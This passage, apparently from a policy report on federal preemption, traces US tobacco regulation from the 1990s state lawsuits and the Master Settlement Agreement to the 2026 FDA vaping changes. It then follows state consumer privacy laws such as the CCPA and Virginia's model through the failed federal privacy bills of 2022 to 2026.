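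Private lawyers paid for much of the work in return for a share of any money recovered, so the state did not have to match the industry's legal budget. Minnesota and West Virginia sued later that year, and more than forty states eventually brought cases. Minnesota relied heavily on consumer-protection and antitrust law, claiming that the companies had agreed among themselves to mislead the public and hold back safer products.

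The lawsuits also exposed what the companies had known. In 1994 a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool. They showed that its executives had privately discussed nicotine's addictiveness in the early 1960s. Yet the heads of seven tobacco companies had just told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Minnesota's lawyers then obtained tens of millions of pages through court orders. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others in 1996 by settling with several states. The next year it acknowledged that smoking was addictive and agreed to help the states against its rivals.

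### The national deal that Congress did not pass

On June 20, 1997, the largest tobacco companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national agreement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept FDA regulation and give up much of their advertising. In return, they would get protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct, and a yearly limit on what they could owe in other suits.

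The attorneys general could settle their own states' claims, but they had no authority to limit the rights of millions of smokers or to give a federal agency new powers, so those parts of the agreement needed an act of Congress. Some public health leaders objected to the legal protection, while others thought it acceptable in exchange for FDA regulation.

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, sponsored the bill. As it moved through the Senate, the companies' legal protection shrank and their costs rose to more than $500 billion, including charges that would add $1.10 to the price of a pack of cigarettes within five years. In April 1998 the companies withdrew their support. They spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase on working people. In May the Senate voted to remove the remaining limit on damages, and on June 17 a motion to end debate won 57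 votes to 42, three short of the 60 it needed.

The companies still faced the states' lawsuits. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had by then settled separately for about $40 billion in total, so the remaining states had reason to expect large sums without help from Congress.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

On November 23, 1998, the attorneys general of the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The four companies sold about 97 percent of American cigarettes.

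The tobacco companies agreed to pay the states an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying indefinitely. The base payment is now $9 billion a year before adjustments for inflation and the number of cigarettes sold. Each company pays according to its current share of sales, so the payments work much like a tax on each pack. The largest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed, and smokers bore most of the cost. States could spend the money as they liked and have used only a few percent of it to reduce smoking.

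The marketing limits include bans on:

- cartoons in advertising and other marketing aimed at young people
- billboards and advertisements on public transport
- clothing and other merchandise with cigarette brand names
- payments to show cigarettes in films
- free samples, except in places closed to minors

Each company may sponsor only one event or series a year under a brand name. The agreement also closed the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, and required the companies to keep their court documents online. It created a foundation to run antismoking campaigns. In return, the states gave up their claims, but individual smokers kept the right to sue. The companies did not accept FDA regulation.

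If the four companies raised their prices to pay the states, a manufacturer that had not signed could undersell them. The drafters therefore gave smaller manufacturers and state legislatures financial reasons to support the arrangement.

Manufacturers that joined the settlement within 90 days owed nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share or 125 percent of their 1997 share, whichever was larger. Each state also had a strong reason to pass an escrow law for manufacturers that stayed out. The law required them to deposit money for every cigarette they sold in the state, at a rate that rose to about 38 cents a pack from 2007, before adjustment for inflation. The state could draw on the deposit if it won a judgment against the company. Otherwise, the company got its money back after 25 years.

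States that failed to pass or enforce the law risked losing money. If participating companies' combined market share fell by more than two percentage points from its 1997 level, and the agreement was a significant cause, their payments could fall by three times the excess. A drop of seven points would therefore cut the payments by 15 percent:

3 × (7 − 2) = 15

The cut would apply only to states that had not enforced an escrow law, and all 46 passed one. Outside manufacturers still gained market share by exploiting gaps in the early versions, reaching about 8 percent by 2003, and most states then tightened their laws. Smaller companies argued that the arrangement violated antitrust law or was a compact among states that needed the consent of Congress, but federal appeals courts upheld it.

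High school smoking fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. The agreement probably contributed through higher prices and fewer advertisements, but many states also raised cigarette taxes in those years, so it does not account for the whole decline.

### What Massachusetts could not do by regulation

Massachusetts tried to go further. In January 1999, two months after joining the settlement, its attorney general issued rules to "close holes" in it. The rules banned outdoor tobacco advertisements within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Shops within that distance had to place indoor advertisements at least five feet above the floor. Retailers also had to keep tobacco products behind the counter.

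Manufacturers and retailers sued. In *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that the 1969 clause preempted the advertising rules for cigarettes. Massachusetts argued that it was regulating where advertisements appeared, a traditional matter of local zoning, not their content. Justice O'Connor replied that Congress had preempted all state requirements and prohibitions of this kind, and that Congress's own broadcast ban was also a rule about where companies could advertise.

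The clause did not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco, but the Court struck down the same rules for those products under the First Amendment. In some cities the rules would have banned nearly all outdoor advertising of products that adults could legally buy. The Court noted that the five-foot rule did little for children, since some are taller than that and shorter children can look up. It upheld only the rule on keeping products behind the counter. States could still ban sales to minors and apply the same zoning rules to cigarette advertisements as to all others.

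The settlement's ban on cigarette billboards stayed in force, although the Court had just struck down a narrower state restriction. In *Cipollone*, Stevens had reasoned that federal law did not preempt claims based on an express promise in an advertisement, because state law does not "impose" a duty that a company accepts voluntarily. The same reasoning helps explain how the states got by contract what they could not require by law. The tobacco companies also did not want to challenge the ban in court, unlike the truck makers who later sued to escape their agreement with California.

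### What Congress gave FDA in 2009

FDA had first tried to regulate tobacco under its existing powers. In August 1996 it declared that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and issued rules on their sale and advertising. The Supreme Court struck down the rules in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026) explains that FDA may not leave a drug or device on the market if it is not safe for any therapeutic use. Cigarettes could not meet that test, yet other statutes showed that Congress meant them to stay on sale. The Court concluded that Congress had kept tobacco outside FDA's jurisdiction.

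The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on June 22, 2009, created a separate regulatory system for tobacco. It banned cigarette flavors other than tobacco and menthol. It also let FDA restrict advertising and sales and set further standards for tobacco products, including limits on nicotine. Only Congress could ban cigarettes altogether or require companies to remove all nicotine.

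A product that was not on the market by February 15, 2007, needs FDA's permission before anyone can sell it. The manufacturer has to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of public health". According to *Flavored vapes led to a major shake-up at the FDA* (Ma, Jarman and Hartmann-Boyce, 2026), this means the benefits to the whole population must outweigh the risks. Major cigarette brands already on sale did not have to pass this test. In 2016 FDA extended the act to e-cigarettes, nearly all of which were new enough to need authorization.

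Philip Morris had publicly supported FDA regulation since about 2000 and helped negotiate the bill with the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The company wanted predictable rules and a better reputation after years of litigation. It also sold about half the country's cigarettes, and limits on advertising and new products make it harder for smaller rivals to take customers from the market leader. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Health groups accepted the alliance because it helped produce large majorities, 307 to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate.

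### The powers states kept

Section 916 of the amended federal food and drug law divides authority between FDA and the states. It bars state and local requirements that differ from or add to federal ones on certain subjects (FDA, *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*).

| States may not add to or depart from federal requirements on | States keep their authority over |
|---|---|
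| Tobacco product standards | Sale, distribution and possession |
| Permission to sell new products | Access and use by people of any age |
| Adulteration and misbranding | Exposure to tobacco products |
| Labeling | Advertising and promotion |
| Registration | Reports that companies must make to the state |
| Good manufacturing standards | Fire safety |
| Products sold as less harmful | Taxes and product liability |

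The act thus bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones for how companies make and label tobacco products, but lets them set stricter rules for how shops sell them. Congress also loosened the 1969 clause, which is in a different statute, so states may now restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. This removed the preemption obstacle that had defeated Massachusetts, though the First Amendment still limits such restrictions.

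Bans on flavored products are hard to classify as either sales restrictions or product standards. Manufacturers argued that a ban on selling flavored e-cigarettes was really a product standard, because a company could comply only by making a different product. R.J. Reynolds pointed to a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let California enforce a preempted slaughterhouse rule by banning sales of meat produced in violation of it.

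At least three federal appeals courts have rejected the argument, holding that the federal standards govern production, while a sales ban applies to the finished product. One court conceded that the line "will not always be easy to draw", but even if a flavor ban were a product standard, the clause preserving state power over sales would still allow it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Reynolds's appeal in 2023. By then Massachusetts and California had banned the sale of most flavored tobacco, including menthol cigarettes, which federal law still allows.

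### Smoke-free laws, fire-safe cigarettes and the minimum age

The federal acts of the 1960s left states and cities free to decide where people could smoke. Minnesota required nonsmoking areas in restaurants and other public places in 1975. In 1990 San Luis Obispo, California, banned smoking in all indoor public places, including bars. California applied a similar rule to most indoor workplaces in 1995 and to bars in 1998. More than half the states now ban smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars, but Congress has never passed a general law on the subject.

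States also changed the cigarette itself. Burning cigarettes dropped on beds and sofas had long been a leading cause of deadly house fires, and members of Congress had sought a federal fire-safety standard for cigarettes since the late 1970s. Congress funded research but did not require manufacturers to change their cigarettes. In June 2004 New York began enforcing the country's first standard, which allowed no more than a quarter of a brand's cigarettes to burn to the end in a laboratory test. Manufacturers complied by adding bands of thicker paper that slow burning, so a cigarette tends to go out if nobody is smoking it.

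The companies at first made the new cigarettes only for New York, evidently because maintaining two versions cost little. Fire-safety groups urged other states to copy New York's test exactly, so the industry faced the same test in each state that passed a law. Reynolds announced in 2007 that it would convert all its brands, and by July 2011 every state had a law in force. The 2009 act deliberately left fire safety to the states, and Congress never had to set a standard.

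The higher minimum age for buying tobacco started in the town of Needham, Massachusetts, which raised it to 21 in 2005. Hawaii became the first state to follow, in January 2016, and 18 other states and the District of Columbia had joined it by late 2019. The 2009 act did not let the FDA set an age above 18, so only Congress could raise it nationally. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, supported a national increase, as did Juul, an e-cigarette company under pressure over teenage vaping. Some health groups suspected that the companies hoped to avoid stricter limits on flavors.

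Congress added the new age to a spending bill that President Trump signed on December 20, 2019. States may still go further. Brookline, Massachusetts, bans tobacco sales to anyone born in this century, and the state's highest court upheld the ban in 2024.

### Do city laws speed up or slow down state laws?

These cases suggest that local laws build support for wider ones, but they are all successes. A successful local law could also satisfy the people who wanted action most, leaving nobody to press the state legislature for a statewide law. Shipan and Volden (2006) tested both possibilities in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, calling the first a snowball effect and the second a pressure valve.

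The researchers examined antismoking laws in all 50 states and in cities of more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. By 2000, 40 states restricted smoking in government buildings, 32 restricted it in restaurants, and 31 restricted sales of cigarettes outside their original packs, which make it easier for children to buy them. The researchers estimated how the odds that a state without a given law would pass it in a given year changed with the share of the state's people already covered by city laws. They controlled for the strength of tobacco and health lobbies, the share of adults who smoked, tobacco growing and the state government's ideology, among other factors.

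City laws had no clear effect on average. The average hid opposite effects in different kinds of state, depending on how professional the legislature was. Professional legislatures have better-paid members, more staff and longer sessions. On an index in which higher scores mean more professional, the estimated effect was:

change in log odds = (−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism) × share of people covered

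The two effects cancel out at a score of about 0.32. When city laws cover another ten percent of a state's population, the odds of a state law fall by about 27 percent in a state with a score of 0.10 but rise by about 28 percent in a state with a score of 0.50. Shipan and Volden suggest that full-time legislators with staff have time to learn from cities and can earn credit for copying them. Part-time legislators, they suggest, are more likely to treat the matter as settled.

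For restaurants, they repeated the test using legislators' pay as the measure. Where legislators received no salary, the chance of a state law in a given year was 4 percent if no cities had acted, but close to zero if city laws covered half the population. Where legislators earned $70,000, the chance was under 2 percent in the first case and more than 16 percent in the second.

Strong health lobbies had a similar effect, using local laws to argue for a state law. But that result was statistically clear only for the sales restrictions, and the measure of lobbying strength came from a single 1994 survey.

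States also responded to each other and to the federal government. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a law raised the odds of adopting one by 59 percent. After Congress threatened in 1992 to withhold health grants from states that did not stop tobacco sales to minors, the odds that a state would adopt a law against selling cigarettes outside their original pack tripled.

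The study cannot fully establish that local laws cause state inaction, because campaigners may turn to the cities when a state's legislature will never act. The finding about professional legislatures held when the researchers used other measures and removed unusual states. It also fits McCann, Shipan and Volden's later study of discussions in Congress. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, such discussions made a state law less likely in states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, perhaps because legislators hoped Congress would deal with the problem.

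### How the industry used state legislatures against cities

Tobacco companies found city councils harder to influence than state legislatures. Their lobbyists could not cover so many councils, and council members often knew the residents who asked for a law. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, said in 1995 that the industry could never win at the local level. The industry responded by getting state legislatures to pass weak smoking laws that barred cities from passing stronger ones.

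A typical law might require restaurants to offer a nonsmoking section and forbid any city to require more. Legislators could then claim to have acted on smoking, and the industry had blocked stricter rules in the cities, which were the most likely to adopt them. This was defensive preemption at the state level, with a weak state law serving as the ceiling for local rules.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied the 675 largest American cities and found that coercion by state governments influenced local antismoking laws, as did learning, economic competition and imitation of larger cities. Some states later removed their restrictions on local laws, and the number that barred local smoking rules for government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009.

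### How long each step took

Congress overrode the states much faster than it built a system of its own.

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report to the first federal override | January 1964 to July 1965 | 1 year 6 months |
| First override to the broader one | July 1965 to April 1970 | 4 years 9 months |
| Mississippi's lawsuit to the Master Settlement Agreement | May 1994 to November 1998 | 4 years 6 months |
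| FDA's first tobacco rule to a statute authorizing one | August 1996 to June 2009 | 12 years 10 months |
| New York's fire standard to laws in force in every state | June 2004 to July 2011 | 7 years |
| Needham's minimum age to the federal one | 2005 to December 2019 | About 14 years |

The 1965 act passed quickly, partly because the industry wanted it and the federal rule was about to take effect. But the companies fought FDA's authority in the 1990s, and the 2009 act passed only after the largest of them had come to support that authority.

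### Whether the 2009 law has lasted

The 2009 act has survived three changes of party in the White House. Its main provisions on cigarettes and the powers it left to the states remain in force. But the act relies on FDA to review new products and remove illegal ones, and both review and enforcement have weakened.

FDA was struggling to regulate e-cigarettes well before 2025. It had received applications for more than 25 million products, and shops openly sold flavored disposable vapes that it had never authorized. By some estimates, unauthorized Chinese devices made up 80 percent of sales. Even so, the share of high school students who had vaped in the previous month fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 5.2 percent in 2025, according to Reason's *Marty Makary's Irrational Resistance to Flavored Nicotine Vapes Drove His FDA Resignation* (2026), an opinion piece that favors wider access to vapes.

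In January 2025 the second Trump administration withdrew a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes. That April it removed the head of the FDA's tobacco center, Brian King, and laid off many of the center's staff, including people who wrote its regulations. It also closed the main federal office on smoking, which was part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

On May 5, 2026, the FDA authorized fruit-flavored vapes for the first time. The two products work only near the phone of a user who has proved their age. Three days later, the agency announced that it would not act against certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches still awaiting authorization. According to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the policy only the night before. The agency took no public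 comments. FDA commissioner Marty Makary, who had resisted flavored vapes, resigned on May 12.

The administration argues that the policy lets enforcement focus on the worst products, such as vapes that look like toys, and gives adult smokers alternatives to cigarettes. Most researchers agree that vaping is much less harmful than smoking. Critics object that companies can now sell products before FDA has checked whether they help smokers or attract new users. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that current and former officials expect hundreds more products to reach the market. King told the Associated Press that the policy favors large companies because few others can afford the studies needed to reach the advanced stage of review that the policy requires.

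FDA named a permanent director for its tobacco center in September, after months of upheaval (Perrone 2026, *FDA fills four senior roles*). The statute still requires companies to get permission before selling a new product, but the May policy has made that requirement much weaker for the products it covers. A future administration could withdraw the policy without a vote in Congress.

States can respond by banning or restricting sales, since those powers do not depend on what FDA does. They have less control over how companies make tobacco products, although federal inaction may leave some room there too. The Congressional Research Service describes litigation against Juul in which a federal court allowed state-law claims over the design of its e-cigarettes, partly because FDA had not yet set design standards for them. The court dismissed the claims over the nicotine warning, for which FDA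 had already prescribed the exact words.

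## The California Consumer Privacy Act and the unfinished fight over a federal privacy law

The United States has no general federal law on what companies may do with personal data. Federal statutes cover only particular kinds, such as medical records, bank records and data that websites collect from children under 13. In 2018 California became the first state to pass a general law on consumer data, and 23 states had one by November 2026. Since 2022 Congress has considered three major bills that would have replaced these laws with a national standard, but has passed none of them.

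### A ballot measure and a seven-day deadline

California's law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. Californians who gather enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to the voters, and Mactaggart spent about $3 million on a privacy measure for the November 2018 ballot. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the campaign against it. Facebook dropped its opposition in April 2018, after journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

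The measure would have let consumers sue over any violation. It would also have been hard to change, because the California legislature cannot amend a law voters have passed unless the law itself allows it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the last day to take it off the ballot. Legislators put the new text into an existing bill on June 21. Both chambers passed it unanimously on June 28, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day. Business groups disliked the bill but did not try to stop it, because they preferred a law that the legislature could amend before it took effect in January 2020.

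The California Consumer Privacy Act covered companies that did business in the state and had more than $25 million in annual revenue, held data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or earned half their revenue from selling data. It gave Californians the right to:

- find out what data a company has collected about them and obtain a copy
- have the company delete data it collected from them
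- stop the company from selling their data
- use these rights without getting worse service in return

Companies need consent before they sell data about anyone under 16. The act defines a sale as an exchange for money or "other valuable consideration", which can include letting an advertising firm collect data on a website's visitors in return for free analytics.

The compromise weakened enforcement. The attorney general would enforce most of the act but had to give companies 30 days to fix a violation first. Consumers could sue only over certain data breaches that resulted from poor security, for $100 to $750 each or their actual losses. Even so, a breach affecting a million Californians could cost a company between $100 million and $750 million.

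In 2019 the attorney general backed a bill to let consumers sue over other violations, but it failed in the state senate, and business groups sought new exemptions. Mactaggart then turned to another ballot initiative, Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020 with 56 percent of the vote. It added rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data, such as health details or precise location. It also removed the 30 days businesses were guaranteed to fix violations and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, with a budget of at least $10 million a year.

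Proposition 24 also made the act harder to weaken. The legislature can amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purposes, which include protecting privacy, and a court can strike down an amendment that doesn't. These limits don't bind Congress, which could still preempt the whole act with an ordinary statute.

The agency has kept adding detailed requirements. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026), companies with more than $100 million in revenue that handle data on many Californians must have an independent auditor assess 18 areas of their cybersecurity. They must certify the first audits by April 2028. Rules on automated decisions take effect in January 2027.

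### Companies that extended the rights nationwide

In November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would honor the California act's main rights for customers throughout the United States. A few weeks later Mozilla similarly let Firefox users everywhere delete the technical data that the browser had sent the company.

The evidence for these changes is mostly the companies' own announcements. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, but a company can still change its policy for the future. California also deserves only part of the credit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect in May 2018, and Microsoft had already offered the regulation's main rights to consumers worldwide. Because Microsoft had built the tools for Europe, it could offer them in the other 49 states at little extra cost.

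Other companies grant the rights only where state law requires them. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to the attorneys general of 11 states that require companies to honor opt-out signals, browser settings that tell every site a user visits not to sell their data. National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* reports that he objected that companies were using IP addresses to guess where users lived and ignoring signals that seemed to come from outside those states. A resident of one of those states could lose the protection while traveling.

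Websites face a different cost comparison from makers of cars or heaters. Suppose a site has 100 million American users, 12 million of them in California. If 5 percent of users opt out and the site loses $40 a year in advertising revenue for each one, extending the right to opt out to the other 88 million would cost $176 million a year. Checking users' locations costs far less. Companies that earn little from selling data can afford to offer everyone the same policy, but those that depend on it have good reason to keep a separate policy for Californians.

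### Virginia's alternative

In March 2021 Virginia became the second state with a comprehensive law. Most later states followed its structure and vocabulary, not California's.

| | California, as amended in 2020 | Virginia, as passed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Sale for money or anything else of value, and sharing data for advertising based on activity across different sites | Sale for money, targeted advertising, and profiling used for important decisions |
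| Sensitive data | Consumers can limit its use | Companies need consent first |
| Browser opt-out signals | Companies must honor them | No requirement |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and privacy agency, with no guaranteed chance to fix violations | Attorney general only, after 30 days to fix violations |
| Private suits | Certain data breaches only | None |
| Dedicated agency | Yes, with power to write rules | No |
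| Data on employees | Covered since 2023 | Not covered |

Virginia's law has weaker enforcement than California's but stronger protection for sensitive data. It requires companies to get consent before using such data, whereas Californians have to ask a company to limit its use.

Colorado also passed a law in 2021, followed by Utah and Connecticut in 2022, seven states in 2023 and seven more in 2024. No state passed one in 2025. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed laws in 2026, bringing the total to 23 according to Jones's *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (2026), a press release from a technology trade association. National Law Review counts 24 because it includes Florida's law, which applies mainly to very large companies.

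The association warns that a growing patchwork of definitions, exemptions and consent rules raises costs for national businesses. Daniel Solove, a privacy law scholar, wrote in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) that the laws have more in common than not. Mondaq's *The Privacy Patchwork Grows* also predicts that companies will be able to reuse most of their existing compliance programs for the four new laws. But the laws still differ in important details. Alabama's law covers companies with data on more than 25,000 residents, while Oklahoma's usually starts at 100,000. Oklahoma's 30-day period for fixing violations has no end date, but Louisiana's similar provision expires in July 2027.

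States that began with Virginia's model have also gone beyond it. Colorado and Connecticut require companies to honor opt-out signals. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data and limits what data companies may collect. In 2026, five states, including Virginia, tightened their laws by adding restrictions on data such as precise location and children's data, as Quinlan reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*.

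### How much industry shaped the Virginia model

Critics of the Virginia model often call it an industry bill, and in Virginia's case there is good evidence for that. Reuters reported in November 2021, after reviewing internal company documents, that Amazon had drafted the bill and had raised its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. Microsoft also supported it. The text drew heavily on a Washington State bill sponsored by Reuven Carlyle, a Democratic state senator. That bill had failed repeatedly, largely because the state's two chambers disagreed over whether consumers should be able to sue.

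It is harder to prove that industry caused the model to spread. Companies and trade groups promoted it elsewhere, but legislators had their own reasons to use a text another state had already passed, and it won support in both Democratic and Republican states. The later amendments also show that industry did not control the text once states adopted it.

Industry was most successful at keeping private lawsuits out of state privacy laws. None of the comprehensive laws passed before 2026 gave consumers a general right to sue. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a bill that would have let consumers sue some large companies, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, partly because of that provision.

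### The dispute over private suits

Companies' main example of what they fear is the Biometric Information Privacy Act, a narrower law that Illinois passed in 2008. It requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or scans of people's faces. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that recognized faces in users' photographs.

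In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could have violated the law each time an employee scanned a finger to use a company computer. An employee who did so twice a day for 250 days would have 500 claims, worth at least $500,000 if a court awarded damages for each. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The next year, the state legislature limited each person to one recovery.

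Supporters of private suits answer that a right means little if nobody enforces it. Regulators can pursue only a small share of violations, and a new president can change the Federal Trade Commission's priorities. In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) calls enforcement perhaps the most essential part of any privacy bill, but also points out that Texas has become one of the leading enforcers with a fairly weak law, because its attorney general has a large budget and uses it. State officials can therefore make companies comply without private suits, though such suits matter more where officials are less active.

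The amount and type of damages can matter as much as the right to sue. A law can limit damages to actual losses, exempt small businesses or give companies time to correct a violation before they can be sued. These options made a compromise possible in 2022.

### The 2022 bargain

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was the first comprehensive privacy bill with senior sponsors from both parties. Republicans accepted private lawsuits, and Democrats accepted preemption of state laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022.

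The bill would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide what a customer had asked for or to serve one of a list of permitted purposes. This approach, called data minimization, differs from California's and Virginia's because it doesn't depend on consumers reading notices and opting out. The bill would also have banned discriminatory uses of data. Starting two years after it took effect, consumers could have sued over many violations, mostly for their actual losses.

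In return, it would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions. A long savings clause would have preserved others, including the Illinois biometric law, general consumer-protection statutes and Californians' right to sue over data breaches. The committee also agreed to let California's privacy agency enforce the federal act.

California still objected. Both committee votes against the bill came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, after the committee rejected Eshoo's amendment to let states pass stronger laws. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's attorney general and its privacy agency also opposed preemption because they wanted to keep the power to respond to new technology without waiting for Congress. On September 1 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another California Democrat, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law.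 The bill never reached the House floor.

Another obstacle besides California was Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. She considered its enforcement provisions too weak and refused to support it. The bill included a private right of action, although Osano, a privacy software company, attributes her refusal partly to the lack of one.

### The canceled vote of 2024

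In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House committee, published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It kept the 2022 bill's main bargain but removed the two-year wait for private suits. It would also have displaced more state law, including the Illinois biometric statute, which the 2022 bill would have preserved. People in Illinois could still have claimed damages at the state statute's rates for similar violations of the federal act.

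A subcommittee approved the draft in May. In June the sponsors tried to win over House Republican leaders by removing the protections against discrimination. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, and the Republican leaders still opposed the bill, partly because it allowed private suits. The full committee was about to vote on June 27 when McMorris Rodgers canceled the meeting.

This time the bill failed mainly because of divisions among Republicans, although California's agency had again opposed preemption. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said two years later that agreement was not easy "even among members on the same side of the aisle", according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (2026). Republicans responded by writing the next bill without Democrats.

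### The SECURE Data Act

A group of committee Republicans led by Joyce introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026, after working on it for 15 months. According to the law firm Hunton, the bill largely follows the framework adopted by most states with privacy laws. It would let consumers see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data. The bill would create a national register of data brokers, companies that sell data about people who are not their customers.

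| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "covered by" its provisions, with a long list of exceptions | A similar test and list, but with less protection for Illinois's biometric law | Any that "relates to" its provisions |
| Private suits | Over many violations, after a two-year wait | Over many violations, without that wait | None |
| Limit on collecting data | What a requested service needs, or a listed purpose | Much the same | What the company needs for purposes it has disclosed |
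| Discriminatory uses of data | A new ban | A ban in the April draft, removed in June | Restates existing law |
| Furthest stage | Full House committee approved it | House subcommittee approved it | House subcommittee held a hearing |

The change from "covered by" to "relates to" could displace many more state laws. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a railroad case, the Supreme Court treated "covering" as the narrower term, which displaces a state law only if the federal rules largely take over the same subject. The Court has read "relating to" in the airline statute to reach any state law connected to airline prices, routes or services.

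People use state wiretapping laws to sue websites for recording their online chats. The 2026 bill has no rule on wiretapping, so these laws might survive the older test. But a recorded chat is personal data, and a court could easily find that the laws relate to the bill's rules on processing such data. National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026) expects the clause to end some claims under state wiretap and consumer-protection laws. Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act* adds that the clause may also apply to the Illinois biometric law and Washington's health data law. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it could even block data breach claims based on earlier court decisions rather than statutes.

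The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law. They would first have to describe the violation in writing and give the company at least 45 days to fix it. A company that fixed the violation and promised in writing not to repeat it would owe nothing for it. This would give honest companies a chance to correct mistakes, but it would also let a company ignore a duty until a regulator noticed.

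According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill's drafters defend not allowing private lawsuits by noting that the usual state framework doesn't allow them either. The spread of Virginia's model has thus helped industry in Congress. If every state had copied California, a federal bill based on the states' common ground would have looked different. Companies that helped write a moderate law in one state could later present it as the consensus of many.

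The bill would still be an improvement for residents of the 27 states without a comprehensive law. It would change little for people in states whose laws are close to the original Virginia model, apart from adding the data broker register and giving companies longer to fix violations. Californians would lose their privacy agency's rules, their broader definition of a sale and probably the right to sue over breaches. The bill would be a weaker federal ceiling, in the terms used for the earlier cases.

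### The June hearing

Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that both parties at a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026 described the bill as friendly to business but disagreed about whether that was good. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the hearing, said that whether Americans' data was protected depended "entirely on which state they're in". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, named the law in his home state of Kentucky as the model. He argued that a similar federal law could win support from both parties because a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor had enacted Kentucky's.

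Democrats objected that Republicans had left them out of the drafting. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the committee, listed state laws that he believed the bill would override. He said Maryland could no longer ban the sale of sensitive data, and Californians could no longer have all data brokers delete their information with one request. He also named laws on robocalls, civil rights and children's safety online, though courts would have to decide how many of these relate to the bill.

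Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that the bill's data minimization rule would let a company collect whatever it liked if it disclosed a purpose in a privacy policy that few people read. Two Republicans had related doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask permission before sharing people's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon questioned whether clicking "yes" on a page he had barely read amounted to consent.

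Supporters outside Congress emphasize compliance costs. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* argues that current laws impose competing requirements on businesses and give consumers different rights in different states. Tom Kemp, who heads California's privacy agency, replied that the bill would reduce protection for tens of millions of Americans.

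### After the November 2026 elections

By September the bill's chances of passing that year were already "vanishingly small", Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan. Few legislative days remained, and no privacy bill had real support from both parties. Democrats then won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate as of December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The SECURE Data Act will expire with the old Congress in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House they no longer control.

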